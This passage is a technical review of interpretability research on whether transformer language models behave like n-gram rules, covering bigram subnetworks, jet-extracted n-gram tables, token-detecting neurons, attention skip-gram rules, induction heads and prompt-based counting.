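Necessity tests need a control, because removing any large enough piece of a network makes its predictions worse. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, remove the same number of randomly chosen components of the same types and compare the results:

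necessity = (accuracy without the random components − accuracy without the part) / accuracy of the intact model

If a model normally gets 80% of answers right, but 70% after the random removal and 30% after the part is removed, the part's necessity is 0.5.

Even a part that passes this test may have little to do with the task. Li and Subramani studied five models on six tasks, including addition, simple logic and science questions, and found the attention heads and MLP layers most important to each task. Removing a task's own components lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's components. With another method of identifying the components, the gap was 5.4 points. The important MLP layers were mostly the same across tasks. Removing individual neurons, the small units inside an MLP layer, caused much more specific damage. But the important neurons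 changed from one example to the next. In a typical example, only about 4% of them were important in at least half the examples.

A network also may not use all the information it contains. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tests for this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a fact from a layer's vectors. The test removes the direction that a probe relies on, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats this until no probe does better than chance. In one model's parity task, removing 23 directions lowered a new probe's score to 0.514, where guessing gives 0.5, but the model still solved the task. This suggests the model didn't need the answer that earlier probes had read from that layer.

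### A bigram predictor inside larger models

Chang and Bergen looked for the smallest part of a transformer that makes bigram predictions. They used Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to 1 billion parameters. For each model they trained a mask, which multiplies every weight by a number between 0 and 1. A value of 0 removes the weight and a value of 1 keeps it. The weights themselves stay frozen, so the training can only select from what is already there. It minimises this loss:

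loss = cross-entropy(bigram distribution, masked model's distribution) + λ · (average mask value)

The first term is smallest when the masked model reproduces the bigram probabilities, and the second penalizes keeping weights. With λ = 100, for example, keeping another 1% of the weights lowers the loss only if it reduces the cross-entropy by more than 1.

Each mask value is σ(m/T). Training adjusts m, and T shrinks by about 0.1% at every step. An m of 0.5 gives a mask value of 0.62 when T is 1 and 0.99 when T is 0.1. The values therefore move towards 0 or 1, and after 5,000 to 10,000 steps nearly every weight is either kept or removed. The remaining weights form a bigram subnetwork.

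To test sufficiency, Chang and Bergen ran each subnetwork alone on English web text and recorded its surprisal (loss) at each token. They then correlated these surprisals with those from bigram probabilities. The table compares the best subnetwork for each model with the full model.

| Model | Full model's correlation with bigrams | Subnetwork's correlation with bigrams |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.737 | 0.961 |
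| Pythia 160M | 0.690 | 0.964 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.650 | 0.983 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.632 | 0.987 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.624 | 0.979 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.582 | 0.985 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.583 | 0.986 |

The correlation stops improving once the subnetwork has about 10 million weights, whatever the size of the model, and much smaller subnetworks come close. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork of 1.4 million weights, or 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings, reaches a correlation of 0.959. The mask does not cover the embedding matrices, which turn tokens into vectors and the last layer's vectors into scores, so their roughly 200 million parameters also remain.

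The full models' predictions are much less like bigram predictions, especially in the larger models. In Pythia 1B, the correlation between the full model's surprisals and bigram surprisals is 0.632, so bigram surprisals account for about 40% of the variation. Given "This is a sentence that", the subnetwork in Pythia 1B continues with "the most of the most popular in the first time", while the full model writes sensible sentences about friends, family and teachers.

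To test whether the subnetwork was necessary, Chang and Bergen removed it from the full model. The loss rose drastically, and the models could no longer write; GPT-2 large produced only line breaks. Removing a random set of weights of the same size, spread over the layers in the same way, had almost no effect.

These few weights are essential to the model, but that doesn't show that they only supply bigram statistics. If they did, a model without the subnetwork should still be able to do other things, such as repeating a name from earlier in the text. Chang and Bergen describe this as the ideal result of a necessity test, where removing a part takes away only its own behaviour. But when the subnetwork was removed, the model's other abilities collapsed too. The subnetwork may do something that every prediction needs, like the MLP layers that different tasks shared in Li and Subramani's experiments.

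The vector at each position starts out representing the current token, and by the last layer it has to represent the next one. The bigram subnetwork may help with this conversion early on, since in Pythia 1B, 82% of its weights are in MLP layers, and the first MLP layer has more than any other. Chang and Bergen measured how far the vectors at each layer would have to turn to match either the starting vectors or the final ones. In GPT-2 large, the median angle to the starting vectors rises from 0 to 56.2 degrees in the first layer alone, while the angle to the final vectors falls from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees. The bigram subnetworks produce a similar turn, while random subnetworks of the same size produce a much smaller one or none. Later layers probably depend on this early conversion even when their own contribution has nothing to do with bigrams.

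Other evidence suggests that the mask found weights with a special role. Chang and Bergen also trained masks to imitate the full model instead of the bigram table, again with a penalty for keeping weights. When few weights remained, the masked model's predictions were closer to the bigram predictions than to the full model's. In Pythia 1B, one such mask kept 0.93% of the weights and included 38% of the bigram subnetwork, about 15 times the overlap expected by chance. If only a small part of a language model can be kept, the part that best imitates the full model seems to be close to a bigram predictor.

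The subnetworks also persist after the whole model stops behaving like a bigram table. In Pythia 1B, they match bigrams best at around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model does. Later in training, more weights are needed to extract the same information. Chang and Bergen estimate that 500,000 weights can reach a correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 but only 0.919 at step 143,000, perhaps because the model has adapted some of those weights to finer predictions.

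The main reason for caution is that the search for a mask is very flexible. Chang and Bergen replaced all the weights in Pythia 1B except the trained embeddings with random ones, and searched again without a penalty for keeping weights. They found a subnetwork with a correlation of 0.986, almost the same as in the trained model. When the embeddings were random too, the best correlation was 0.896. The trained embeddings hold much of the information, but they reach only 0.628 with nothing between them, so the mask was able to build the missing connection from random weights.

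This is similar to the problem of choosing rules in hindsight. Without a penalty, a mask typically keeps about half the weights. For Pythia 1B, choosing which half takes up to 805 million bits, or about 100 megabytes, and some of the bigram information could be in that choice. A mask that keeps only 0.17% of the weights can carry at most about 15 million bits, so the sparse subnetworks are much harder to dismiss. But the comparison with trained embeddings and random weights used masks without a penalty. A more informative test would measure how well a random network does with 1.4 million weights.

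Chang and Bergen's results are consistent with the idea that a transformer makes a bigram prediction in an early layer and then revises it, but they do not claim that it does, and they note that existing tools can't settle the question. Applying the model's output matrix directly to an early layer often gives meaningless results. Adding a linear step trained to translate the early layer can produce a good bigram prediction even from the raw input embeddings, before the network has computed anything.

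### Reading n-gram tables from the weights

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, extract n-gram tables from a model without using text or a target, both of which are needed to train a mask. Their tables contain scores that parts of the network assign, while Nguyen's contain counts from the training data.

Their method starts from the fact that each layer adds its output to the residual stream. In a network with two layers, information can travel from input to output along four paths: through neither layer, through only the first, through only the second, or through both. Every further layer doubles the number of paths. If all the layers were linear, the model's scores would be exactly the sum of the scores from the separate paths. Real layers are not linear, so Chen and colleagues use jets, a generalisation of the Taylor expansions that approximate a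 curve near a point with a polynomial. This lets them rewrite the model as

model's scores = sum of the scores from the chosen paths + remainder

Only attention moves information between positions, so a path that skips every attention layer depends only on the current token. Such a path gives a score to each possible next token, and running the whole vocabulary through it produces a complete bigram table. For Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the table has about a billion entries. A path through one attention layer can depend on two tokens and gives a trigram table, which would have about 33 trillion entries for the same vocabulary. Chen and colleagues did not go beyond trigrams.

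Many of the highest-scoring pairs in Llama-2-7B's table complete a single word, such as "book" followed by "mark". The tables for individual MLP layers can be more specialised. The path through one MLP layer in OLMo-7B, another open model, favours adding "-ing" to the current token, as do the paths through two MLP layers in Llama-2-7B. To test this, Chen and colleagues removed the layers. In OLMo-7B, the score for "-ing" fell by 0.58, which reduces its probability relative to any token with an unchanged score by a factor of 1.8. In Llama-2-7B, it fell by 14.61 for one of the layers, a factor of about 2 million. Such a large fall shows that the layer matters, but it could be due to general damage as well as the loss of an "-ing" rule.

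Trigram rules were harder to confirm. In *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, an earlier version of the work, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) found heads in OLMo-7B's first attention layer whose tables contained recognisable phrases. One head favoured completing "for use" with "purposes", but removing it lowered the score for "purposes" by only 0.0019, or about 0.2% in relative probability. The largest effect among the four heads they list was 0.157, for a head associated with mathematical notation. Chen and colleagues suggest that several components support the same prediction, so removing one makes little difference. The small effects could also mean that the phrases in the tables hardly affect the model's predictions.

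Chen and colleagues expect the remainder to be large for bigram paths and say that such paths may explain only a small part of a model's behaviour. They report a close match with the model's scores (cosine similarities often between 0.85 and 1), but for a different use of the method, which splits the computation for a particular sentence and keeps information from the whole context.

On ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, the original Llama-2-7B scores 21.25 and its chat version scores 0. In the bigram tables, however, the total probability of word pairs from a list of toxic ones barely changes, from 0.03445 to 0.03377. Someone who had only the two tables would not have predicted the change in what the model writes. Chen and colleagues conclude that the chat version's additional training hides toxic associations instead of erasing them, and difficult prompts can still bring them out.

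### Neurons that detect words and phrases

Earlier work found signs of n-gram lookups in individual neurons. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT, a family of open transformers with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. A neuron in these models outputs exactly zero unless something activates it, so it is easy to record when each one is on. They ran more than 5 million tokens of varied text through the models and looked for neurons that meet two conditions:

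- One to five tokens account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations.
- The neuron is active at least 95% of the times that one of these tokens appears.

The first condition excludes neurons that respond to many different words, and the second excludes those that respond to a word only in some contexts. In the largest model, 5,351 neurons (about 0.2% of its MLP neurons) meet both conditions, nearly all of them in the first half of the network. Each usually responds to variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. Neurons in different layers mostly respond to different words, and together they cover more than 10,000 tokens, about a fifth of the vocabulary.

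An active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Voita and colleagues compared these vectors with the output vectors for each token. The neuron for "weather" raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", as a row in a bigram table would. It also lowers the score of "weather" itself, and over 80% of the token-detecting neurons likewise lower the scores of the tokens they detect. This fits the conversion that Chang and Bergen later measured, since a vector that starts out representing "weather" has to stop doing so before it can represent the next word. However, Chang and Bergen find that much of the conversion happens in the first layer, while the OPT neurons are spread over many layers.

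Voita and colleagues report similar patterns for sequences of two and three tokens, with more specialised neurons in larger models. Of the single neurons found so far, these most closely resemble the longer lookups in Nguyen's suffix ruleset. However, the method only records when neurons are active and what they would add to the prediction. It doesn't test what the model would predict without them. A few thousand neurons could also account for only some of the billions of possible phrases.

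### Skip-gram, absence and counting rules

All of these methods are most informative about the current token or a short phrase. Friedman and colleagues extracted rules from attention heads, which can connect tokens at any distance. They used GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each.

They describe the vectors entering and leaving a head in terms of features. A feature is a direction in the vector space that tends to correspond to something recognisable, such as a word or a topic, and only a few are active at any position. A small network called a sparse autoencoder finds these features by learning to rebuild each vector from as few of them as possible. There are 24,576 input features for each layer and 2,048 output features for each head.

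The activation of an output feature at position t can then be written as

activation(t) = σ(Σ a(t, i) · f(k, i) · value(k)), summed over positions i ≤ t and input features k.

Here f(k, i) is how active feature k is at position i, and value(k) is how much feature k raises or lowers the output feature. In this formula σ usually means that negative totals become zero. The attention weight a(t, i) also depends on features. Before the weights are scaled to add up to 1, it is

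exp(Σ f(q, t) · f(k, i) · match(q, k)), summed over all pairs of features q and k.

The number match(q, k) is how strongly feature q at the current position directs attention to feature k at an earlier position. Because value(k) and match(q, k) come directly from the head's weights, the rules describe the head's computation rather than just reproducing its output.

There are about 600 million possible pairs of input features for each output feature. To find the important ones, Friedman and colleagues proceed as follows:

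1. Keep the 100 earlier features k with the highest values.
2. For each of these, keep the 100 current features q with the highest match. This leaves 10,000 pairs.
3. Rank the pairs, either by value(k) × match(q, k) or by how much a small change in the match would affect the output feature on sample texts.
4. Read each of the top pairs as a rule.

A pair with a high value and a high match is a skip-gram rule that makes the output feature active. One output feature in the first layer responds at the word "then" in passages such as "If that's his attitude, then". Its highest-ranked pair has "If" as the earlier token (value 0.139) and "then" as the current token (match 0.132), giving a product of 0.018. The best pair with the next-ranked earlier token, "Both", has a product of only 0.008 (0.108 × 0.076). A single rule, "If ... then", therefore explains most of this feature's behaviour. Other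 features take more rules to explain. One that responds in passages about cars has rules that combine each of the earlier words "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck" with several current words, such as "cruise".

An absence rule results from competition for attention. Another first-layer feature activates at "com" near the end of a web address because "com" attends to the earlier "://", but the feature stays inactive if the address contains "twitter". The match between "com" and "twitter" (0.097) is stronger than the match between "com" and "://" (0.079), so "twitter" draws attention away from "://". This attention does not activate the feature because the value of "twitter" is −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://".

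Suppose that in an ordinary web address, "://" receives 80% of the attention and the other tokens have no effect. The total is then 0.80 × 0.119 = 0.095. If "twitter" is also present and takes 44% of the attention, leaving 36% for "://", the total falls to 0.36 × 0.119 − 0.44 × 0.007 = 0.040. The percentages are invented, but the values 0.119 and −0.007 come from the model. Nearly all of the fall is due to the diverted attention rather than the negative value. If the feature needed at least 0.06 to become active, it would respond to most web addresses but not to Twitter's.

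A researcher who looked only at texts that activate this feature would probably describe it as "the end of a web address", since the sample would not include the Twitter addresses. Friedman and colleagues found absence rules for over a fourth of features in the first layer, and these rules were more common in later layers. To check that competing tokens have this effect, they added one to four copies of a competing token to the start of texts that fit a skip-gram rule. Each additional copy further lowered the output feature's average activation. In ordinary text, the competing token appears in only 5% to 25% of the passages that fit the skip-gram rule.

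Counting rules depend on how often something occurs. Attention can spread over many tokens, so repeated words can add to a feature's activation. In one first-layer head, a feature tends to be more active when "games" has appeared several times. Friedman and colleagues give only a few examples of such rules and have no general method for extracting them.

Friedman and colleagues tested the skip-gram rules on 100 randomly chosen features from each head, using the rules to predict whether a feature would be active. Around 100 rules were enough to describe a majority of features well. But the test was fairly easy. Half of the examples were the passages where the feature was most active, and the other half were random passages where it was inactive. They acknowledge that a random passage seldom looks like one that should activate the feature, so rules that are too broad are rarely penalized. A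 list that includes "If ... then" but ignores everything that might block it could still score well.

The rules fit later layers less well, and those layers need more of them. In the first layer, the input features correspond to tokens, so a rule can be read as a pattern of words. In later layers, the input features are produced by earlier attention and MLP layers. Describing a later rule in terms of words would therefore require further rules for its input features, and the method doesn't cover the MLP layers.

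The test measures whether these rules predict an output feature, while a rule in Nguyen's sense has to give a next-token distribution. The "If ... then" feature might make "you" or "we" more likely as the next word, depending on what later layers do with it. Skip-gram rules show that some heads match simple patterns over long distances, but they don't show how much this matching contributes to the final prediction.

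The set of rules is not small either. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads with 2,048 output features each, for a total of 294,912 features, and each feature has its own list of rules. At 100 rules per feature, the full description would have about 29 million rules, slightly more than the 28 million weights in the matrices of the attention layers. The exact total would differ, since some features need only one rule and others need more than 100, but it would still be large. The description would also leave out the MLP layers, which contain about two thirds of the weights outside the embeddings.

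As with Nguyen's rules, only the templates are few. Predicting what the heads do would require the 29 million entries as well as the three templates (skip-gram, absence and counting).

A short list of rules might still be enough if a few accounted for most predictions, as a single pair does for the "If ... then" feature. Friedman and colleagues rank rules only within each feature, so testing this across the whole model would require ranking the rules by their effect on the next token, keeping the best few hundred, switching off the rest of the attention computation and measuring how many predictions stay the same.

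## Rules whose counts come from the prompt

After "One day, R" in Roxy's story, Nguyen's model predicts "oxy", while the closest n-gram rules predict "over" or "emy". A program could predict "oxy" without using the training data by searching the story for earlier occurrences of "R" and copying what followed them. Nguyen leaves out this kind of rule, noting that studying training-data statistics "does not include in-context learning", a model's use of new information in its prompt.

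### A fixed procedure with a new table for every prompt

The calculation is the ordinary n-gram formula with the prompt in place of the training set:

P(t | prompt) = (earlier places where the last k tokens occur and t comes next) / (earlier places where the last k tokens occur)

With k = 0, the rule gives each token its frequency in the prompt so far. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* points out that the matched tokens need not be adjacent. For example, a program could match the last and third-last tokens and count what came next.

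Whether this is a pre-set rule depends on whether only the procedure, or also its predictions, must be set in advance. The procedure fits in a few lines of code and needs no stored table, so it is much smaller than any of Nguyen's rules together with its counts. It is the same for every prompt, but its predictions depend on the prompt. The training data make "a" likely after "upon", whereas "oxy" is likely after "R" only because of this story. In a story about a girl called Rita, the same procedure might predict "ita".

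Under the test suggested earlier, a simple program must be able to check a rule's condition by matching tokens and then get the prediction from counts. Being a fixed procedure isn't enough, because a transformer with frozen weights is also a fixed procedure for turning a prompt into a prediction. Prompt counting passes the test if the program may compare tokens with each other as well as with a fixed list, so it is reasonable to call it n-gram-like. A model that relied on it would still support a different claim from the one Nguyen tested, because its behaviour would be simple but nobody could predict it from the statistics of the training data.

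### Induction heads

Transformers learn a circuit that does roughly this for k = 1. An invented example is the prompt "Zorp Vandel sold tea, and everyone liked Zorp", where we assume each word is one token.

1. In an early layer, an attention head at each position attends to the position just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The vector at "Vandel" then contains the information that the previous token was "Zorp".
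2. In a later layer, another head at the final "Zorp" attends to positions where the previous token was "Zorp". This leads it to "Vandel", and it raises the score of "Vandel" as the next token.

The second head is the induction head, though researchers often use the name for the whole circuit. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this head depends on an earlier layer because "Vandel" and the second "Zorp" share no information until the first head has done its copying.

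The prompt can also override what is common in the training data. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a text that has already mentioned Michael Jordan. When "Michael" appears again, an induction head promotes "Jordan" over "Jackson" or "Faraday".

Skip-gram rules could imitate this, but with Nguyen's vocabulary of 32,678 tokens it would take over a billion of them. Each rule would have to specify its tokens, as in "if 'Zorp Vandel' occurred earlier and the current token is 'Zorp', predict 'Vandel'", so every ordered pair of tokens would need its own rule. The induction head only has to test whether two tokens are the same.

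Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, look for these heads by showing a model 50 random tokens twice in a row. A head's score is the average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. Training-data counts are useless on random tokens, so a high score has to come from matching within the prompt. They found that the heads appear after about

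N = 574,000 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

training tokens, where B is the number of sequences in each training step and C is their length. For 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, N is about 46 million, which is very early in training. The formula held for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

Models seem to learn the circuit because it helps them predict repeated text. No induction heads formed when the training sequences were 16 tokens or shorter, or when only 30% of the sequences contained naturally repeated bigrams. Aoyama and colleagues also mention evidence that models use a different set of heads when a prompt gives a few solved examples of a task, so induction heads probably explain only part of in-context learning.

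### Matching several tokens

If two different tokens have followed "Zorp", matching "Zorp" alone doesn't determine which comes next. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, found heads that match two tokens. They trained transformers on prompts containing 10 to 20 strings from a randomly generated artificial language, with a new language for each prompt. In a model with eight layers and one head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 both attended to the previous token. Working in series, they gave each position the identities of the two tokens before it. The head in layer 5, which the researchers call an n-gram head, then attended to the token that had followed the current pair. Given "A B C" and later "A B", it attended to "C".

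They also measured how far the predictions of a 12-layer transformer were from those of other methods, using the same variational distance as Nguyen. The distance was 0.21 to a counter that matches two tokens and 0.36 to the true probabilities of the language. The transformer was therefore closer to the counter than to the right answer, and easy text can't explain that shared error. Some of the error could still arise because the transformer and the counter were given the same few strings, and those strings were misleading. But a method that tries to reconstruct the language's hidden states was given the same strings, and it was farther from the transformer than the counter was, at 0.31.

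A small network matched the transformer most closely, at 0.16. It received only the next-token frequencies after matches of zero, one and two tokens and learned how to combine them. The transformer was apparently weighing short and long matches against each other.

Prompt counts are useful for ordinary text too. Akyürek and colleagues replaced two layers of a 340-million-parameter transformer with fixed heads that match one, two and three tokens. The modified model reached a perplexity of 15.82 after training on 7 billion tokens of natural text, compared with 16.96 for the unmodified model. A transformer of that size apparently doesn't learn to use repetition fully by itself.

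### Counting partial matches

Long matches are even rarer in a prompt than in a training set, so an exact counter soon runs out of examples. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) prove that a two-layer attention circuit can get around this by letting every earlier position vote for the token it holds:

P(t) = Σ w^m(s), summed over earlier positions s that hold t, divided by Σ w^m(s), summed over all earlier positions s

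Here m(s) is the number of matches between the last k tokens of the prompt and the k tokens before position s, compared position by position. Each match adds a fixed amount β to the attention score, and softmax exponentiates the score, so each match multiplies the attention weight by w = e^β.

Suppose that k = 2 and the prompt is "A B C D B D A C D B D A B". Eleven positions have two tokens before them and can vote:

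| The two tokens before the position | Weight of each vote | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | w² | C |
| another token, B | w | D, D |
| A, another token | w | D |
| neither matches | 1 | A, A, B, B, B, C, D |

C receives w² + 1, D receives 3w + 1, B receives 3 and A receives 2. Dividing by the total, w² + 3w + 7, gives these probabilities:

| w | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
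| 2 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| very large | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At w = 1, context makes no difference, so the result is the frequency of each letter. When w is very large, only the exact match matters, so the circuit becomes an ordinary trigram counter and gives C essentially all the probability from a single example. In between, D has three partial matches and C has one full match, and D is more likely than C until w reaches 3.

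The same probabilities also come from mixing four counting rules, which can be written as Nguyen's templates with counts from the prompt. A rule's share of the mixture is proportional to its number of matches times (w − 1)^j, where j is the number of tokens it keeps. For w = 3:

| Template | Pattern | Matches | Share of the mixture | P(C) | P(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | none | 11 | 0.44 | 2/11 | 4/11 |
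| `+` | B | 3 | 0.24 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| `+*` | A * | 2 | 0.16 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| `++` | A B | 1 | 0.16 | 1 | 0 |

For C, this gives 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.40, as before. The third row is a non-contiguous match, which works exactly like one of Nguyen's wildcard rules. The circuit has no equivalent of his drop rules, because it always compares tokens at the same distance.

Classical n-gram models also mix short and long contexts. In Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, an engineer sets each context length's share once for all text, whereas in the attention circuit the shares depend on the matches in the current prompt. If "A B" had never occurred, its share would be zero and only the shorter patterns would determine the prediction, much as in backoff.

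Another classical remedy is to add a small constant to every count, so no token gets a probability of zero. The circuit can do this if every prompt begins with a special start token. The matching head gives that token a constant amount of attention and spreads this attention evenly over the vocabulary. With exact matching and a constant of 1, the probability of C in the example falls from 1 to (1 + 1)/(1 + 4) = 0.4, and the other three letters get 0.2 each.

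The prompt and one fixed number, w, determine the whole mixture, so anyone can calculate the circuit's prediction in advance. If a model worked this way, nobody would need to choose rules in hindsight.

The evidence that any model works like this comes from synthetic data. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues proved the result for a simplified transformer without MLP layers. They then trained small transformers on Markov chains, artificial sequences built from five symbols in which each symbol depends only on the previous two. In one version of the task, contexts that end in the same symbol tend to have similar continuations, so a partial match helps predict the next symbol. There, a circuit with only two adjustable numbers, one for each of the two previous positions, predicted about as well as fully trained transformers, including a standard one with MLP layers. The attention patterns agreed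 too. The first layer copied the last two symbols forward, and the second spread its attention over full and partial matches, with more weight on a match with the most recent symbol. But these models had only two attention layers and were trained only on Markov chains.

### Induction heads in pretrained models

*A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) tests models trained on ordinary text, mainly three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The prompts repeat a few chunks in random order, and each chunk contains the same random tokens in a different order. If the chunks are "b c a" and "c b a", "c" is followed by "a" in one and by "b" in the other, so an attention head that treats all past successors of "c" alike can't predict which comes next.

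All the models learned to predict these sequences accurately. Induction heads in the early layers attended to successors from any chunk, but some in later layers came to attend more to successors from the correct chunk. Removing all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models' performance to chance and severely damaged the third's, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. This is good evidence that the models need induction heads for the task. It doesn't show whether they use n-gram matching or something more sophisticated, since an n-gram counter that matched enough tokens could usually tell the chunks apart too.

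The researchers also removed one head that copies the previous token. An induction head in the next layer still attended to past successors but almost completely lost its preference for the right chunk. So the copying head seems to pass on information about more than one earlier token, like the two copying heads that Akyürek and colleagues found.

A test in English used a text that mentions San Antonio and the Alamo, then San Francisco and the Golden Gate bridge, and ends "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San". A late induction head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while an early one attended about equally to both. Matching "San" alone gives a tie, and "liked San" has not occurred before, so the late head seems to use the mention of the Alamo. But the text begins "I visited San Antonio", so "I" stands two words before "San" both there and at the end, and a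 circuit that counts partial matches over three tokens would prefer "Antonio" without relying on the Alamo. Saanum and colleagues report the same preference across 32 prompts, and prompts without such coincidences would be the most informative.

### Pretrained models and prompt counters

A direct comparison needs sequences whose correct probabilities are known and which the training data don't help predict. Two studies use hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes from step to step and each state makes some symbols more likely than others. For example, the hidden state could be the weather, and the symbols could be diary entries that record only whether someone carried an umbrella. Yesterday's entry and earlier ones all give evidence about today's weather, so a good predictor has to combine them.

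Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, gave sequences from 234 hidden Markov processes to open Qwen and Llama models without further training. The models' accuracy approached the theoretical optimum when the process was fairly predictable and its state changed quickly. Of the prompt counters tested for comparison, which matched up to three symbols, the bigram counter did best. The longer counters used more information but had too few examples of each pattern. In a typical setting, with eight hidden states and eight symbols, Qwen2.5-7B did better than every counter.

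These were exact counters, so the result leaves room for something softer. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, compared 12 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with a wider range of methods on 75 processes. No method matched the models everywhere. One that did well is the linear n-gram predictor, which gives each possible next symbol the score

score(t) = Σ a(t, i, symbol i places back), summed over the last n places i,

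and adjusts the numbers a to fit the prompt so far. With four symbols and n = 4, it has 64 numbers to learn, while a full table of four-symbol contexts would have 1,024 entries. It can therefore learn from a much shorter prompt, at the price of ignoring how the symbols combine. Like the circuit with partial matches, it uses a window of recent tokens and gets something from each of them separately.

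The researchers looked closely at two kinds of process. In the easy kind, the latest symbol nearly reveals the hidden state, so a bigram counter is close to optimal. In the hard kind, the symbols are noisy and the state changes slowly. On a hard process, the model performed as well as the linear predictor by the 64th symbol, while the bigram counter still lagged behind after 4,096 symbols.

The researchers then intervened in Qwen3-1.7B. While the model processed one sequence, they replaced part of its internal vector with values derived from another, and checked whether its prediction shifted to what a given method would predict for the second sequence. On the easy process, swapping the bigram information worked nearly as well as swapping the optimal estimate of the hidden state. On the hard process it had essentially no effect, although a probe could still read the bigram prediction from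 the vectors. Swapping the information used by the linear predictor worked best across both processes. The model thus seems to use bigram-like statistics when they are enough, and otherwise a softer combination of recent symbols. These experiments involved at most eight symbols, and the probes could detect only information that the model represents in a fairly simple way.

N-gram counters outperform language models when the pattern is long and the model has to write the continuation itself. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, generated sequences of A, B and C in which each letter depends on the previous one, two, four or eight. They gave models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash the first 256 or 2,048 letters and asked them to continue. The n-gram counter used only those same letters, backed off to shorter contexts when it found no match, and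 sampled its continuation from the counts.

One of their measures compares the generated letters with the context they follow:

gain = average of [log q(letter | context) − log q(letter)],

where q gives the true probabilities. A gain above zero means that the text fits the real rules better than letter frequencies alone would explain. When one to four letters mattered, the gain was often positive, and the language models sometimes beat the counter. With eight, the gain of several models collapsed or turned negative, while the counter's stayed fairly stable. On a second measure, the distance between the true next-letter probabilities and those in the generated text, the counter was the best of all methods at order eight.

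The order-eight task is hard for any method. There are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible contexts, and a prompt of 2,048 letters can contain fewer than a third of them, so the counter must often have relied on shorter contexts. The second measure is also noisy because a context that occurs only once in the generated text has just one letter after it, which gives that letter an estimated probability of 1. Even a perfect generator would score poorly on this measure. But the counter faced the same difficulties as the language models. Giving the models the exact rules and probabilities did not consistently help either, so failing to work out the pattern can't be the whole problem.

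The studies are compatible because they tested different tasks. Dai and colleagues measured the models' probabilities for the next symbol of a real sequence, in processes where a few recent symbols carry most of the information. Wang and colleagues asked chat models to write a sequence, so the models had to follow instructions and continue from their own earlier mistakes, and the relevant patterns were up to eight letters long. Together, the results suggest that pretrained models are not exact n-gram counters. They predict better than exact counters when weak evidence from several recent tokens has to be combined, about as well when the last token carries nearly all the useful information, and worse when the task requires long exact matches.

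Nobody seems to have made the same comparison on ordinary prose with Nguyen's rules. A simple test would be to add the partial-match formula to his rulesets, with w fixed beforehand, and measure how often it agrees with the model where the training-data rules fail. His test stories are only about 220 tokens long, and few phrases recur within one. The improvement would probably be largest for names like Roxy and small for most other words.

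## From single predictions to generated text

Nguyen's experiments never used the rules to generate text, so a disagreement at one token had no effect on the next. During generation, a disagreement can change the text that follows. In Roxy's story, for example, the model's top token after "She" was "would" and the rule's was "climbed". Continuing from each choice would have produced different stories from that word on.

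Under greedy decoding, a rule writes the same passage as the model only if their top tokens agree at every step. Suppose that they agree with probability p at each token, independently of the other tokens. The probability that they agree on n tokens in a row is then pⁿ:

| Agreement per token | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% (stories, full ruleset) | 29% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 68% (Wikipedia, full ruleset) | 15% | 2% | 0.04% |
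| 57% (stories, backoff) | 6% | 0.4% | 0.001% |

At 78% agreement, the rule and the model would produce an average of only 3.5 matching tokens before they first differed. The first two rows also overstate how well the rules would do, because those rules were chosen in hindsight, which someone writing with the rules alone couldn't do.

Two texts sampled from the same model also soon diverge, so sampling calls for comparing the probabilities that the rule and the model assign to whole passages. The variational distance between their distributions over passages is at most the sum of the average distances at each token. For the full ruleset on the stories, the average is 0.274. If it were the same on generated text, the sum would pass 1, the largest possible distance, at the fourth token. An average distance of 0.274 per token therefore doesn't guarantee any overlap between the two distributions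 for passages of four or more tokens.

### Runs of agreement

Agreement at one token is not independent of agreement at the next, which probably makes long runs more common than the table implies. Suppose that half of all ten-token passages are easy, with 96% agreement at each token, and the other half are hard, with 60%. The average is still 78%, but the chance of agreement on all ten tokens rises from 8% to 34%, almost entirely because of the easy passages. This increase depends on easy tokens being clustered. If easy and hard tokens alternated, every passage would contain five hard tokens and the chance would fall to 6%.

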